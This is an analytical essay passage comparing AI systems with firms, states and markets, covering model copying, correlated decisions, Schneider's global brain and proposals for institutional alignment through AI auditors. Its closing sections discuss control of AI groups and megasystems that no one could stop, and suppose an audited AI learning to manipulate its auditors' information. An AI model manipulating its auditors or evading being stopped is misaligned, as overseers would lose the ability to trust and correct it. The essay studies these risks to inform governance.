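Farrell and Shalizi object to treating any of these systems as minds. They write that markets, bureaucracies and existing AI all lack anything we could reasonably call intentions. People have long talked about nations and markets as if they were intelligent beings, and Farrell and Shalizi think people now borrow much of what they say about AI from those older debates.

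This is an objection to calling the systems one kind of agent, but not to calling them one kind of system, since they would all lack intentions. Farrell and Shalizi themselves group them as social technologies that work by simplifying the world.

List's conditions for agency are a bigger problem for the idea that these systems are one kind, because they separate firms and states from trained models. Firms and states have a good claim to goals of their own, but trained models don't. Neither do markets, which have no procedure for adopting a goal. Whether groups of AIs do depends on how they work.

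### Members that can be copied but cannot leave

A firm that wants to double its workforce has to hire and train people, while the owner of a group of AIs can copy the existing members. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for this might grow about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of about 1.5 times in hardware performance for the same money, 2.5 times in spending on hardware and 3 times in the efficiency of methods, then round the result down from about 11 to 10. Ten years of such growth would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion, enough to replace each instance running today with more instances than there are people. Growth may well slow before then, and better models may each need more computing power. Even so, what economists know about how firms grow is a poor guide to a workforce that can expand like this.

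Copies of a model also share weights, which can affect whether they block an illegal order as well as how accurate they are. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of twenty officials, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If twenty copies of one model hold the posts and always decide alike, the chance is only 10 per cent. *The State as a Model for AI Control and Alignment* warns that advances in computing could destabilise international relations by reducing the number of decision-makers involved in a state's actions. Filling the posts with copies could have the same effect without reducing the number of posts.

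Speed makes it harder to adapt old controls. Danzig points out that societies developed controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, alongside the systems themselves. He expects intelligent machines to leave much less time for reflection.

The members of a firm or a state also have interests of their own and some power to protect them. Employees can resign, and citizens can vote or emigrate. A model instance has no other employer to go to, but it can refuse a task. When some agents did so in Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancies, the others carried on without them. A human organisation that lost its staff this way would have to recruit replacements, who might also refuse.

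Existing institutions could also behave differently if they lost their human members. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing human labour and thinking with AI can weaken people's influence over economies and states, including their influence through voting and consumer choice. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason would be weaker if AI did most of the work and fighting, even if the constitution stayed the same.

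Someone who thinks models, firms and states are one kind of system could reply that human organisations also differ from one another in these ways. Conscripts can't resign, for example, so an army of conscripts may resemble an AI group in some ways more than it resembles a law firm. A restaurant chain that copies its procedures in every town is a weaker example, because it doesn't copy its managers, and each branch still has somebody who may notice a mistake in the procedures.

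People can also remove many of the differences by changing how they design AI groups. The owner of a group can use models from several developers, require a delay before important actions, and stop a task whenever an agent refuses it. Such a group would probably behave more like a good committee than twenty identical copies of one model would. Whether a group's members decide independently and can stop the work is often a better predictor of what the group will do than whether they are people or software.

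### Being parts of one system

A heart and a lung are different kinds of organ, but both are parts of one body. In the same way, models, firms and states could become parts of one system without being one kind. Danzig describes markets, bureaucracies and machines as an ecosystem in which each affects how the others develop, and gives the ride-hailing company Uber as an example of a hybrid. The philosopher Susan Schneider expects something larger. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out this argument:

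1. AI keeps improving until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system. This may be a superintelligence or a "savant", which has extraordinary abilities as well as serious gaps.
2. At least one such system is a global brain. It operates across the internet worldwide, adapts as a complex system does, and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes of this system by exchanging information with it in both directions.
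4. If all of this happens, the people connected to the system are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks hyperintelligent systems already exist, since she counts current chatbots as savants. She also thinks people already act as nodes when they use phones and social media, so nobody needs a brain implant to take part. She is less sure whether a global brain exists yet, because it could have abilities nobody has noticed, but she considers one likely within five to ten years.

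The weakest step in the argument is the inference that anyone who exchanges information with a system is part of it. A shop's prices influence what its customers buy, and their purchases influence its prices, but the customers aren't part of the shop. Schneider could answer that a global brain, unlike a shop, has as a node anything that supplies it with information or performs a function for it. The conclusion would then follow, but it would tell us little more than that people and the system affect each other.

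Her comparison of the global brain with economies and flocks of birds has a similar weakness. All of them are complex adaptive systems, meaning that their parts adapt to one another without complete central control and can together behave in unexpected ways. This is a reason to expect surprises from a global brain, but we can't predict those surprises by studying flocks of birds.

Schneider also distinguishes between a global brain that an organisation controls and one that forms goals and acts on them by itself. Only the second would be a group agent. She worries that AI services from different companies could link up into a "megasystem" that nobody designed or understands. Even if developers had made each service safe separately, the combined system might not be safe.

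### What institutions can do for AI safety

Developers often align a model (make it behave as intended) by training it on people's judgments of its outputs. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it won't work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which lasting roles and rules constrain AI agents, as courts and markets constrain people. For example, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They hold that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

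The proposal requires only that checks of this sort work on AI, whether or not AI groups and states are one kind of system. Researchers can test directly whether the checks work.

Institutions can do some things that training each model cannot. If a team breaks a rule because no member saw the whole task, a reviewer who does see it may catch the problem, while training each member further might not prevent it. Institutions can also respond to what a model does after its release. Danzig recommends treating intelligent machines like junior officials, who pass tests before they start but gain most of their authority through experience. The people in charge would keep reviewing a machine's record and widen or withdraw its permissions accordingly.

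Institutions are also better suited than models to handling conflicts between values. Farrell and Shalizi mention the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s and 1940s, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. There is no formula for trading one against the other. A developer can train a model to give an answer, but then the developer has made the choice. Elections, hearings and appeals give the people affected some influence over such choices.

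Institutions can't replace the alignment of individual models. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas want the government's auditing systems to have "distinct, explicitly invested values", such as equity and due process. Somebody has to give the auditors those values and check that they have them, which is the original alignment problem on a smaller scale. It may be easier, since an auditor can have a narrow job and few permissions, but a government would still need to know how to align some model before it could build a reliable auditor from one.

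The auditors also have to be independent. Models share many errors, even across developers, so the labour department's auditor may miss the bias it is meant to detect unless it has its own evidence, such as records of who applied and who was hired.

Courts, legislatures and newspapers can restrain a government separately, but they all depend on being able to find out what it has done. If an AI system's decisions became too complicated for any of them to follow, all three checks could fail at once. AI auditors might be able to follow the decisions, but people would then have to trust the auditors' explanations.

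Checks and balances also depend on people who can withhold their support. *The State as a Model for AI Control and Alignment* uses Hannah Arendt's idea of legitimacy to help explain how a state's constituents restrain it. The members of an AI group may not restrain it in this way, so people outside the group need the power to stop it. A megasystem that spans several companies and countries may have no single owner who could stop it.

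Finally, those under inspection adapt to the inspector. When China's central government judged provincial officials by economic growth, some of them manipulated the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar contests if senior officials start to rely on AI-written reports about their subordinates, because the subordinates can influence the documents the AI uses. An AI system under audit could also learn to manipulate the information its auditors rely on.
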